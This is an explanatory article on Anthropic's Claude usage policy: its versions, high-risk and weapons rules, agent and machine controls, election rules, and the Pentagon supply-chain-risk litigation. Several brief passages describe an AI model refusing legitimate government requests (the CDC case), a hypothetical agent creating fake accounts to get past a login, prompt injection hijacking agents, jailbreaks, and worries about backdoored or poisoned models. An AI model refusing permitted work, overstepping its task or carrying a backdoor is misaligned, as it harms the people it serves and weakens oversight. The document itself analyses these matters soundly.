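# Anthropic's usage policy: its versions, government exceptions and regional restrictions

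## What the policy is and how its structure developed

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets out what people may and may not do with the products of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude family of AI models. Most companies that run online services publish a similar document, usually called an "acceptable use policy". A provider cannot vet every customer in advance, so it lists the uses it forbids, requires customers to accept the list, and reserves the right to cut off anyone who breaks the rules. Anthropic's policy also permits certain sensitive uses, such as medical advice and hiring, if a qualified person checks the model's work and the people affected learn that AI was involved.

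The rules apply to anyone who submits inputs to an Anthropic product. This includes people who use the Claude app, developers whose software sends requests to Claude through Anthropic's API (the interface that lets one program call another), and companies that get Claude through a cloud provider or an authorised reseller. It also includes shoppers who ask a store's chatbot a question without knowing that it runs on Claude.

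### How the policy binds customers

The policy is legally binding because it is part of the customer's contract. Individuals accept Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which include the policy, by using the Claude app. Businesses agree to separate terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), since replaced by a newer version, incorporate the policy "by reference", so breaking the policy breaks the contract, even though the contract does not reprint the policy's text.

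The same clause lets Anthropic update the policy, so a business agrees to rules it has not yet seen. In practice it gets some warning. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) came out a month before its changes took effect, and the *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) came out five weeks before its changes did. Anthropic also offers to email people when the policy changes.

A business's own users often have no agreement with Anthropic. The 2024 commercial terms apply the policy to them through the business, which must make "reasonable efforts" to keep its users within the policy and must answer reasonable requests for information about how it uses the service. Anthropic may suspend the customer's access if it reasonably believes that the customer, or any one of its users, is breaking the rules. The customer must also defend Anthropic against lawsuits that arise from forbidden uses, and pay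 any judgment. The contract otherwise caps each side's liability at twelve months of fees, but the cap doesn't apply to this duty, which could therefore matter more to a small company than losing its account.

The same policy covers customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock. Anthropic's terms for these customers (Anthropic, 2024) allow it to require Amazon to suspend a customer. However, Anthropic sees much less of what these customers do, because it does not see their prompts or the model's answers. Amazon gives it usage data, such as the volume of requests and a notification when someone submits harmful content.

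The policy is separate from the model's refusals. Claude declines some requests because of its training, and Anthropic runs automatic safeguards that block some outputs as they appear. Anthropic states in the current text that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. For example, a security researcher with a legitimate project may trigger a filter. People in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's programmes. An answer from Claude also does not mean that the policy permits the use. Whether using Claude to draft a diagnosis complies with the policy depends on whether a doctor reviews the draft before the patient sees it, which Claude generally cannot tell.

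The policy is also separate from law. Someone who breaks it has broken a contract and usually faces a warning, restricted service or a closed account, though Anthropic reports child sexual abuse material to the authorities. Anthropic forbids some things that are legal in many places, such as erotic chat and, in 2023, sports betting. A customer who meets every condition in the policy may still be breaking the law. Under the current text, users must follow local law wherever it conflicts with the high-risk requirements or adds to them, and any violation of applicable law also breaches the policy.

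### The published versions

Anthropic's public version history contains five versions of the policy. They took effect on 15 September 2023, 6 June 2024, 26 June 2024, 15 September 2025 and 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026), an article for the marketing news site PPC Land. The last version, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), is now in force.

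The public record of Anthropic's usage policy begins partway through its history. The information company Thomson Reuters hosts a copy of Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), dated 15 September 2023 and labelled "Version 1.4", as an exhibit to a contract. Anthropic's *Terms of Service* (2023), in effect from 6 September, already had users acknowledge that they had read and understood an Acceptable Use Policy. A rule that looks original in the September 2023 text may therefore have been a revision.

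"Acceptable Use Policy" and "Usage Policy" are the old and new names of the same document. The June 2024 version is the first in the archive with the title "Usage Policy", but Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2024), which its Irish subsidiary offered from 13 May, already used the new name. Some of Anthropic's contracts kept the old name long afterwards, and the current policy still gives it as an alternative title.

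### From a list of bans to three parts

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) is short and begins with seven groups of prohibited uses that applied to everyone, including fraud, deception, child sexual exploitation and violent or hateful content. A second list, which applied only to businesses, prohibited using Claude for political campaigning or lobbying, covert surveillance, scoring people's trustworthiness, parole and sentencing decisions, or automated decisions about credit, jobs and housing. Most law enforcement work was also prohibited, with exceptions for American police forces doing office tasks or looking for missing persons.

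Businesses that used Claude to give consumers legal, medical or financial advice had to have a qualified professional in the field review its output before it reached the consumer. They also had to disclose that they were using Anthropic's services. Any business with a customer-facing chatbot had to tell people they were dealing with an AI system.

In June 2024 Anthropic rebuilt the document. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) has three parts:

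- Universal Usage Standards, twelve headings of prohibitions for individuals, developers and businesses alike.
- High-Risk Use Case Requirements, which impose human review and disclosure in seven fields: law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment and housing, academic testing and admissions, and journalism.
- Disclosure Requirements for chatbots and for products that serve minors.

Anthropic removed the separate list of prohibited uses for businesses. It moved surveillance, social scoring, sentencing decisions and political campaigning into the universal standards, which extended the bans to individuals. It moved decisions about credit, jobs and housing into the high-risk requirements, which allow these uses if the customer meets the conditions. *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)*, Anthropic's help article for customers, described this as a matter of "more specific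 risk levels" and did not mention that some uses had come off the prohibited list.

The rebuild loosened some rules and added others. Insurance underwriting, admissions testing and automated journalism had no entries of their own in 2023, but from June 2024 all three were subject to review and disclosure requirements. A new sentence in the introduction also lets Anthropic agree different restrictions with certain government customers.

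Anthropic has kept the three-part structure since. The universal standards now run to fifteen headings, with much-expanded rules on weapons and hacking and narrower ones on political campaigning. The high-risk part has changed more. As Rijo notes, eleven named areas have replaced the seven broad categories, and journalism has been dropped. Anthropic has also added rules for machines that Claude's outputs drive without human approval and that could injure someone, such as a delivery robot, an industrial press or a pump that doses a patient. A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time, and limits on things like speed, force or dose must come from the equipment itself or from a controller that does not depend on the model. The third part, now titled Additional Use Case Guidelines, covers chatbots, products for minors, software in Anthropic's directories, and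 agentic use, in which the model takes actions through tools, browsers or connected systems.

### One lender, four texts

Every major version of Anthropic's usage policy has changed the rules for lenders that want Claude to decide personal loan applications, and the changes are more complicated than a move from "banned" to "allowed".

In 2023, Anthropic's list of prohibited business uses included "automated decisions about the eligibility of individuals for financial products and creditworthiness". The ban had no exceptions, but Anthropic did not define "automated". A lender that let Claude approve and refuse people on its own clearly broke the rule, while a loan officer who asked Claude to summarise bank statements and then made the decision themselves presumably did not. It is unclear from the text whether the ban applied if Claude recommended a refusal and an officer signed it off.

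Anthropic settled that case in the June 2024 version, which listed loan approvals and judgments of creditworthiness as high-risk uses within finance. The lender could now use Claude if a qualified professional reviewed each decision before it became final and the lender told its customers that it was using Anthropic's services to inform its decisions. Sending out Claude's decision on an applicant without review would have broken the rules both before and after the change.

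In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the high-risk requirements apply when the model's outputs are "consumer-facing", and not in dealings between businesses. Loans to companies therefore fell outside them. ConductAtlas' *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements*, a page from a service that monitors companies' terms, preserves the clause as it stood in March 2026. It required professional review for "subjective decision-making directly affecting individuals or consumers". Refusing a consumer loan directly affects the applicant, so a consumer lender still needed a reviewer even if applicants saw only a letter from the bank and never Claude's output. The disclosure duty, however, applied only when the customer presented outputs directly to the individual, so a lender that used Claude only internally apparently no longer had to tell applicants about the AI.

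The 2026 text closes that gap by making "credit" its own area. Anthropic defines it broadly as approving or denying a loan, setting its amount, rate or limit, reducing or closing an existing credit line, and producing a credit score for use in any of these. Anyone subject to such a decision must be "clearly told" that AI was used, whether or not they see the output. The lender does not have to name Claude or Anthropic.

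The policy also defines the reviewer's role more exactly. Earlier versions required a "qualified professional" without further detail. The reviewer must now have the training or experience to evaluate the output, hold a licence where the law requires one, review the recommendation "meaningfully", and have the authority to change it.

Approvals need this review as much as refusals do. Anthropic waives it for a few decisions wholly in the individual's favour, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit, but not for approving loans. Anthropic does not explain why, but the exclusion seems sensible, since a loan someone cannot repay may hurt them more than a refusal.

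Anthropic described most of the 2026 changes as clarifications. For the lender, that description is fair for the new detail about reviewers but less fair for disclosure, because the new duty is wider than the one it replaced.

The clearest relaxation since 2023 is an exclusion from the high-risk requirements for cases where Claude applies a fixed rule or formula and exercises no judgment about the individual. If the lender has Claude turn down every applicant whose debts exceed 40% of income, the policy requires neither a reviewer nor a notice, although local credit law may require both. On its most natural reading, the 2023 text banned this as an automated decision about eligibility. Anthropic probably first allowed it in June 2024, when it limited mandatory review to advice, recommendations and "subjective" decisions.

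Much as it did with credit, Anthropic first prohibited the use of Claude for hiring and housing decisions and later allowed it with conditions. But it banned the use of Claude for sentencing and parole decisions in 2023 and still bans it. The current text adds a reminder that criminal justice decisions are not among the high-risk uses that human review can make acceptable.

The conditional approach is harder to enforce than a ban. If Anthropic forbids loan decisions outright, a stream of prompts asking Claude to approve or reject borrowers is evidence of a breach. If it permits them subject to review, the same prompts are consistent with full compliance. To assess the review, Anthropic would need to know who read the recommendation, for how long, and whether they ever overruled it, and the lender holds that information. Anthropic sets no minimum for any of this. The 2024 commercial terms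 allow it to ask the customer for information, but it mostly has to take the lender's word for the answer.

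## The 2025 and 2026 rewrites: weapons, hacking, AI agents and elections

Anthropic has rewritten the policy twice since June 2024, announcing the new texts on 15 August 2025 and 8 October 2026. Each time, it wrote more detailed rules on dangerous uses and relaxed the rules on political campaigning.

Anthropic said it revised the policy in 2025 in response to user feedback, regulation and changes in its products. It had released Claude Code, which writes and runs software, and Computer Use, which lets Claude operate a computer much as a person does. It warned that such abilities could help people create malware or carry out large-scale attacks, and cited its first threat intelligence report, *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (March 2025).

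In 2026 Anthropic said Claude had since taken on longer and more independent work. It also cited new patterns of misuse in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance, which it had documented in a threat report that September. Anthropic described most of the changes as clarifications. That is fair for the hacking rules, but the changes on weapons, machines and voter targeting go further.

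### Weapons

The rule on weapons has grown from one line to six. The table paraphrases each version, using "CBRN" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2025 wording comes from a copy in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*.

| In force from | What Anthropic prohibits |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Designing, marketing, helping to distribute or using weapons, explosives and other systems designed to harm or kill people |
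| June 2024 | Producing, modifying, designing, marketing or distributing them |
| September 2025 | Producing, modifying, designing or illegally acquiring them; developing ways to weaponise or deliver them; getting around legal controls; developing high-yield explosives, CBRN weapons or their precursors |
| November 2026 | Developing, producing, modifying, designing or testing weapons; developing or operating weapons software, including for targeting and fire control; arming drones and vehicles; illegal trade; any work on CBRN weapons or explosive devices, from design to deployment; altering biological or chemical agents to change how deadly or transmissible they are |

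Anthropic did not mention weapons in its August 2025 announcement. The technology site The Verge found the change to the weapons rules by comparing the old and new texts, and reported it in *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape*.

In 2024, asking Claude to design a nerve agent already violated the ban on designing weapons, so naming CBRN weapons in the 2025 policy changed little for such requests. The new wording mattered more for related steps, such as making a precursor chemical, working out a delivery method, or modifying a pathogen so that medical treatments fail.

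The most likely reason for the change is the safeguards Anthropic had introduced three months earlier. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out tiers of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASL), based on how dangerous Anthropic judges a model's abilities to be. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 protections. These aimed to make the model harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its restrictions) and less likely to help anyone develop CBRN weapons, according to *Anthropic tightens Claude usage policy, bans CBRN and high‑yield explosive assistance* (2025), a summary of The Verge's report. Anthropic gave no reason in the announcement, so this connection is inferred from the timing and subject. If it is right, Anthropic was bringing its contract into line with its technical controls. The policy lets Anthropic close the account of someone who asks for help that the safeguards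 try to stop Claude from giving.

The 2026 text extends the weapons rule to software. It bans developing "software or components" for weapons, explicitly including targeting and fire control. Under the 2025 text, an engineer who asked Claude to write a program that aims a gun could have argued that the program was not itself a weapon.

It also bans operating such software, for example by having Claude select targets for a weapon that someone else built. The 2023 text had prohibited using weapons, but Anthropic removed that wording in June 2024, leaving a weapons rule that covered only making and supplying them. A separate ban on "battlefield management", in the surveillance rules, still covered some uses of weapons.

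The rules on marketing and selling weapons have become looser. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic prohibited marketing weapons, so a licensed gun shop could not have Claude write an advertisement. Anthropic dropped that ban in 2025, and the 2026 text prohibits weapons sales only if they are illegal. The new introduction also states that the policy does not exclude any industry as such. An arms manufacturer can therefore use Claude to run its payroll, but not to work on its missiles.

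One new line seems broader than Anthropic intended. It prohibits modifying or testing biological agents to "adjust or optimize" properties such as virulence. Vaccine developers sometimes weaken a virus on purpose, which adjusts its virulence. The section's heading, "Do Not Develop or Design Weapons", suggests that Anthropic does not mean to stop them, but the section has no exception for legitimate research. Anthropic does not say whether researchers who receive adjusted safeguards through its Life Sciences Verification Program are also exempt from the prohibition.

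### Hacking

In 2023 Anthropic listed hacking under "abusive or fraudulent content", alongside spam. In 2024 it moved two lines about breaking into computers to a heading on privacy and identity, and left malware under fraud. It didn't give attacks on computers and networks their own section until 2025.

The wording matters a lot to people who break into computers with permission. For example, a company might hire a tester to find flaws in its server before criminals do. The tester might have Claude search for flaws and then write code that exploits one to prove it is real.

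The 2024 text did not clearly permit this tester's work. Anthropic prohibited "unauthorized access", which did not apply because the client had authorised it. But it also prohibited compromising security, and violating the security of "any" network or computer, and these bans did not mention the owner's consent. On a literal reading, the tester broke the rule as soon as the exploit worked. Anthropic probably never intended this, but a cautious tester could not have confirmed that from the text.

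When Anthropic announced the 2025 section, it said it would "continue to support" work that strengthens security, such as discovering vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent. The word "continue" implies that the tester's work was already allowed. However, the example covers only finding a flaw, and the tester also wants to exploit it.

The 2026 text resolves both questions. Anthropic prohibits discovering or exploiting vulnerabilities "without authorization of the system owner", and adds that the section does not prohibit lawful research, testing or tool development in any of these cases:

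- The user owns or operates the system.
- The owner has authorised the work.
- The work falls within an authorised bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders who report flaws, or within a published policy for disclosing vulnerabilities.

The tester's client has authorised the work, so both the search and the exploit are allowed. A freelancer with no client can also test a company's website if the company runs a bug bounty and the work stays within its scope. The exception seems to cover even malware and denial-of-service tools (which flood a system with traffic until it fails). The lines in which Anthropic bans creating them state no exceptions, but a tester who builds one to try on a consenting client's server is doing "tool development" with the owner's authorisation.

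Anthropic does not define "system owner", so it could be unclear whose permission a tester needs when the client rents its server from a cloud company. A careful tester would get permission from both.

Even with permission, the tester may trigger Anthropic's automatic safeguards, because a request to exploit a server looks much the same whether or not its owner has agreed. The tester can apply to have the safeguards adjusted through the Cyber Verification Program. A verified tester still needs the owner's consent, and attacking a server without it violates the policy.

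### AI agents and machines

A policy based on what people ask for is harder to apply to AI agents, because a user who gives an agent a broad goal may not know which websites it will visit or what it will do there.

Anthropic first dealt with AI agents outside the policy, in a 2025 help-centre article, *Using agents according to our usage policy*, which gave examples of how the existing rules applied to them. Users may not have an agent track people's online activities without notice or consent, use facial recognition websites, or build profiles of people from sensitive characteristics. Anthropic called the examples "non-exhaustive" and said the article did not replace the policy.

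In 2026 Anthropic put the main principle into the policy itself: users are responsible for ensuring that the agents they build or deploy comply, including when those agents act through tools, browsers and connected systems. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article for the German site KIberblick, concludes that a customer cannot excuse a violation by saying that the agent acted on its own initiative.

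For example, a company might tell an agent to collect sales leads, and the agent might create fake accounts to get past a website's login page. The company is still responsible for those accounts, even though nobody there asked for them. This is strict, since Anthropic built the model that made the choice. The argument for it is that the company chose the task and the agent's permissions, and can restrict both. The case is harder if an outsider hijacks the agent by hiding instructions in a web page (prompt injection), but the policy makes no exception for this.

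The rules for physical machines are more concrete. Anthropic requires a human supervisor and safety limits independent of the model, and the machine must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Claude.

The requirement for independent limits is probably the most important one. For example, if Claude controls a robotic arm that lifts boxes near warehouse workers, an engineer could instruct it never to move the arm faster than half a metre per second. That limit may fail if Claude makes a mistake or is manipulated. A speed limit in the arm's own controller still works, because the controller rejects any faster command. It also protects workers when the supervisor reacts too slowly.

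Anthropic exempts household devices that stay within the manufacturer's safety limits and could at worst cause discomfort or inconvenience. It also exempts plans and code that a qualified person reviews before a machine runs them. The rules therefore don't apply to an engineer who has Claude write the arm's program and checks it before loading it. The policy does not specify how many machines one person may supervise. Someone watching fifty arms on a screen might be able to stop any of them but would probably notice an accident too late.

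### Elections and influence campaigns

Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction on elections. Its ban on campaigning and lobbying, which applied to everyone from June 2024, prohibited using Claude to promote a candidate, party, issue or position, even honestly. Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024), published a month before that year's presidential election, restated the ban.

In August 2025 Anthropic said it had considered the broad ban appropriate while the effects of AI-generated content on democracy were unknown. Users had told it that the ban also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. It therefore narrowed the ban to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. In 2026 it also removed the general ban on voter targeting. The deleted line, which Rijo quotes, prohibited "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on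 individual profiles or data".

Suppose a campaign has a list of voters with their ages and occupations. It wants Claude to write one leaflet for everybody and a separate letter to each voter, so that nurses read about hospitals and farmers about subsidies. Anthropic prohibited both in 2024. In 2025 it allowed the leaflet but not the letters. Since 12 November 2026 it has allowed both, as long as the campaign does not deceive anyone.

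The letters still cannot contain false claims about candidates or policies, or pretend to come from someone else. Anthropic also prohibits large-scale automated messages to voters that "conceal their artificial origin". It is unclear whether failing to mention AI counts as concealment, so a cautious campaign would add a notice that AI was used.

The privacy rules offer less protection than they seem to. Anthropic prohibits compiling personal data into profiles for sale without people's agreement, but only "in furtherance of use prohibited under this Usage Policy". The policy no longer prohibits honest voter targeting, so this rule does not appear to stop a data broker from building voter profiles for campaigns, though other rules, such as those on collecting private information and tracking people, might.

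OpenAI has kept a stricter rule. Its *Political campaigning restrictions* restrict individualised or segmented campaign messages, even if a human reviews them first, and the use of its tools to assess which voter should get which message.

There are reasonable arguments for either approach. Campaigns sent different letters to different voters long before AI, and Anthropic's old ban applied even if every word was true. But Claude makes it cheap to write a different letter for every voter, and journalists and opponents cannot easily check promises that only one person has seen. Anthropic's remaining rules cover false statements, but not a campaign that tells each voter something true and leaves out whatever that voter would dislike.

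The change took effect nine days after the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, so the ban on targeting still applied during the campaign. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations over one week, in which requests violating its election rules made up about 0.002% of conversations, or about five if that share refers to the whole sample. The figures describe Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app. A campaign that wanted thousands of personalised letters would more likely use the API, so the figures are weak evidence of how much demand the ban was holding back.

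Anthropic relaxed its rules on honest campaigning and also added a section on deceptive campaigns, whether political or commercial. Anthropic said that state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The section prohibits these networks, hiding who sponsors messages meant to sway opinion, and building or selling tools for deceptive campaigns. It also prohibits planting misleading sources for search engines and AI systems to draw on. For example, a mattress company may not set up ten review sites that pose as independent so that chatbots recommend its mattresses.

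### Enforcement on suspicion

Anthropic has also changed when it may act against a user. The 2024 and 2025 versions allowed it to throttle, suspend or terminate access if "we learn that you have violated" the policy, while the 2026 version allows it to act "if we suspect that you may have violated" it. As Rijo points out, Anthropic also added two milder responses, a warning and a limit on access. It had previously listed warnings among its responses in 2023.

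The new wording is probably closer to how enforcement works. Anthropic often cannot find out whether a user has broken a rule. For example, it cannot tell whether the hired tester is an intruder, because it has not seen the tester's agreement with the client. If Anthropic had to be certain before acting, it could rarely act in time to prevent harm.

The change puts users who have done nothing wrong at risk. Anthropic sets no standard of evidence in the policy and does not reserve termination for confirmed violations, so it could respond to a suspicious request with a warning or by closing the account. The change may be smaller for businesses, because the 2024 commercial terms already allowed suspension when Anthropic "reasonably believes" that a customer is breaking the rules. But reasonable belief is a stricter standard than suspicion, and the policy does not contain the word "reasonably".

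### Clarification or change

Anthropic said that "most" of the 2026 updates clarify existing rules, and it described the controls on machines as an addition. "Most" may well be accurate if every update counts equally. The fake mattress reviews, for example, were already against the rules in 2023, when Anthropic prohibited "deceptive or misleading comments or reviews". The exception for security testers also matches what Anthropic had said a year earlier.

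However, counting the changes treats a minor rewording the same as a new freedom or a new ban. Campaigns can now do something the previous text expressly prohibited, and operators of dangerous machines must meet new engineering requirements. Anthropic has also banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". How much the weapons rule changed depends on the user. Someone arming a drone was almost certainly breaking the old rule, but someone using Claude to operate a finished weapon could plausibly argue that it did not apply.

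Even a change that only clarifies an existing rule can have consequences. Cornelißen warns product teams that once a rule is explicit, a client or their own legal department can hold them to it. Whether a rule is new or a clarification also affects how Anthropic can treat past conduct. A customer who did what the rule prohibits before 12 November 2026 was in breach only if the rule clarifies an older one, in which case Anthropic could suspend the account for that earlier work.

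## Exceptions for government agencies and the dispute with the Pentagon

Some government agencies use Claude under terms they negotiate with Anthropic, which differ from the public rules. In 2026 a disagreement over those terms led the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". This designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it can exclude the company from defence work. Anthropic sued in two federal courts, which reached opposite results.

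### The governmental-customer clause

The exceptions rest on one sentence in the policy's introduction, which allows Anthropic to sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that tailor the restrictions to the customer's "public mission and legal authorities". A tax office, for example, should not get permission for spying that the law leaves to an intelligence service. Anthropic must also judge that the contract's restrictions and any safeguards are adequate to mitigate the harms the policy addresses, but nobody else has to agree.

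The sentence about exceptions in Anthropic's current policy is identical to the one in force from 6 June 2024. It does not require Anthropic to publish the exceptions or to limit them to American agencies.

In June 2024 Anthropic described its exceptions for "carefully selected government agencies". The exceptions allowed legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military action. Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations.

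Suppose an intelligence analyst has thousands of intercepted messages from a foreign army and wants to know whether it is preparing an invasion. The public policy would prohibit using Claude to read them, because it bans tracking people's communications without their consent. An agency with the exception could have Claude read the messages, but still could not have it write fake news reports to mislead the army's commanders.

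At first the exceptions covered only models at ASL-2, the safety tier below the one Anthropic later applied to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said this was the case "at present", and the limit has probably lapsed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), one of the two rulings in the dispute, mentions news reports from around April 2026 that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, a much more capable model. These reports are only indirect evidence that the limit has lapsed, because the agency may not be using Mythos under an exception.

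### Surveillance and police work

Anthropic's public rules on police work have changed since 2023. In June 2024 the company still banned almost all police use of its models, except for office tasks and searches for missing persons.

The current policy instead bans particular uses. Nobody may have Claude make or suggest a decision to investigate, arrest, charge or sentence someone. The policy also bans using Claude to track people without their consent through their location, communications or associations, and this ban now explicitly covers analysing data collected earlier. Anthropic prohibits police applications that impair civil liberties but allows police and courts to use Claude for legal research and analysis.

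This gives police more freedom in some areas and less in others. A police force can now ask Claude to write a leaflet about preventing burglaries without having to argue that this is an office task. But a detective is not allowed to ask Claude which of five suspects to investigate first, even if the detective makes the final choice.

Anthropic has also dropped the exception for missing persons. Someone who has disappeared cannot consent to a search of their phone records, so the current text, read literally, prohibits using Claude for that search. Anthropic probably did not intend this. A police force that wanted certainty could ask for a contractual exception, since it is a governmental customer.

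In September 2025 journalists reported that White House officials resented Anthropic's limits. The open conflict, however, began with the military.

### What the Pentagon's terms allowed

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025, and Anthropic announced the models publicly that June. The Pentagon gets them through other companies' platforms, and those companies agree to a special version of the usage policy.

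By January 2026 this version permitted foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic had said in 2024 that its ban on malicious cyber operations still applied to agencies. The terms therefore appear to have become considerably looser, although Anthropic could argue that a lawful military operation is not "malicious". The terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision.

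Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing these two limits. It cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. If an officer used Claude to compile files on thousands of Americans, Anthropic would find out only if someone told it.

For a long time, the Pentagon did not seem troubled by the limits. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

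### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to remove most of the restrictions but insisted on keeping its limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Anthropic considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. It also argued that surveillance law was out of date because AI makes it possible to monitor Americans in ways that lawmakers had not anticipated, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. The Pentagon held that the military, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations to carry out.

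On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise, he would designate the company a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Under that rule, a cloud provider with a Pentagon contract would have had to stop selling Claude to all its customers, including hospitals.

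Negotiations continued after Hegseth signed the formal designation. The next day, 4 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official leading the talks, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

### Two laws and two courts

*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, an analysis on the law firm Wiley's site, explains that Anthropic received two letters that day, each invoking a different law. It needed two lawsuits because Congress gave the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, sole power to review actions under one of these laws, Section 4713. Anthropic challenged the designation under the other law, Section 3252, and the orders from Trump and Hegseth in a California district court.

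| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

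The difference in wording matters because a company that openly refuses a contract term is hard to describe as an adversary planning to subvert a system. It is easier to argue that a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks is a "person" who might "manipulate" the system.

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that Section 3252 covers covert acts such as planting malicious code, not a public disagreement over a contract. She also found that the Pentagon had not followed the procedures the law requires. It had not explained why milder measures would fail. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, although Pentagon regulations assign such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence.

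The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) took a much broader view of the risk. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a continuing military operation overseas. The majority concluded that the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would work when needed. In a passage quoted by Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

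The courts also differed on the Constitution, so the wording of the two laws does not explain the whole disagreement. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Her best evidence was Michael's memo justifying the designation, in which he wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

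Some evidence supports the D.C. Circuit's reading. Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years, and the Pentagon acted only after Anthropic rejected its terms. However, Anthropic had imposed the same two limits from the start, and Lin found no sign that anyone had called them a security risk until the dispute became public. The government also told her that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. If that was the fear, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the supposed risk.

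The courts also disagreed about fair procedure. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation took effect, because the government had shown no urgency. The D.C. Circuit considered it enough to give prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards. Section 4713 allows an agency to delay notice when it has an urgent national security reason.

Lin's ruling contains the more detailed evidence on how likely Anthropic was to interfere with a military operation. Anthropic cannot access, change or switch off a Claude model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. Any update is a new model, which the Pentagon and its contractors test before use. The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic had a "backdoor" and argued instead that a future model might be "poisoned".

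The worry about refusals is more realistic, since in 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. But it was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Such refusals come from the model's training and could happen under any contract. Testing the model before deployment would do more to prevent them than removing two prohibitions from the terms.

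Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a database entry on the case, describes her as arguing that Anthropic "did fall within" the law's definition of a supply chain risk. The summary probably omits a "not", since that argument would support the majority.

### Where the rulings leave Anthropic

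The rulings can coexist because they concern different government actions. The Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press, 2026). But Lin blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring all business with Anthropic. A defence contractor can therefore use Claude to run its website, but not to carry out its Pentagon contract.

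On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse bases this prediction on the court's reversal of pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, which is a small sample.

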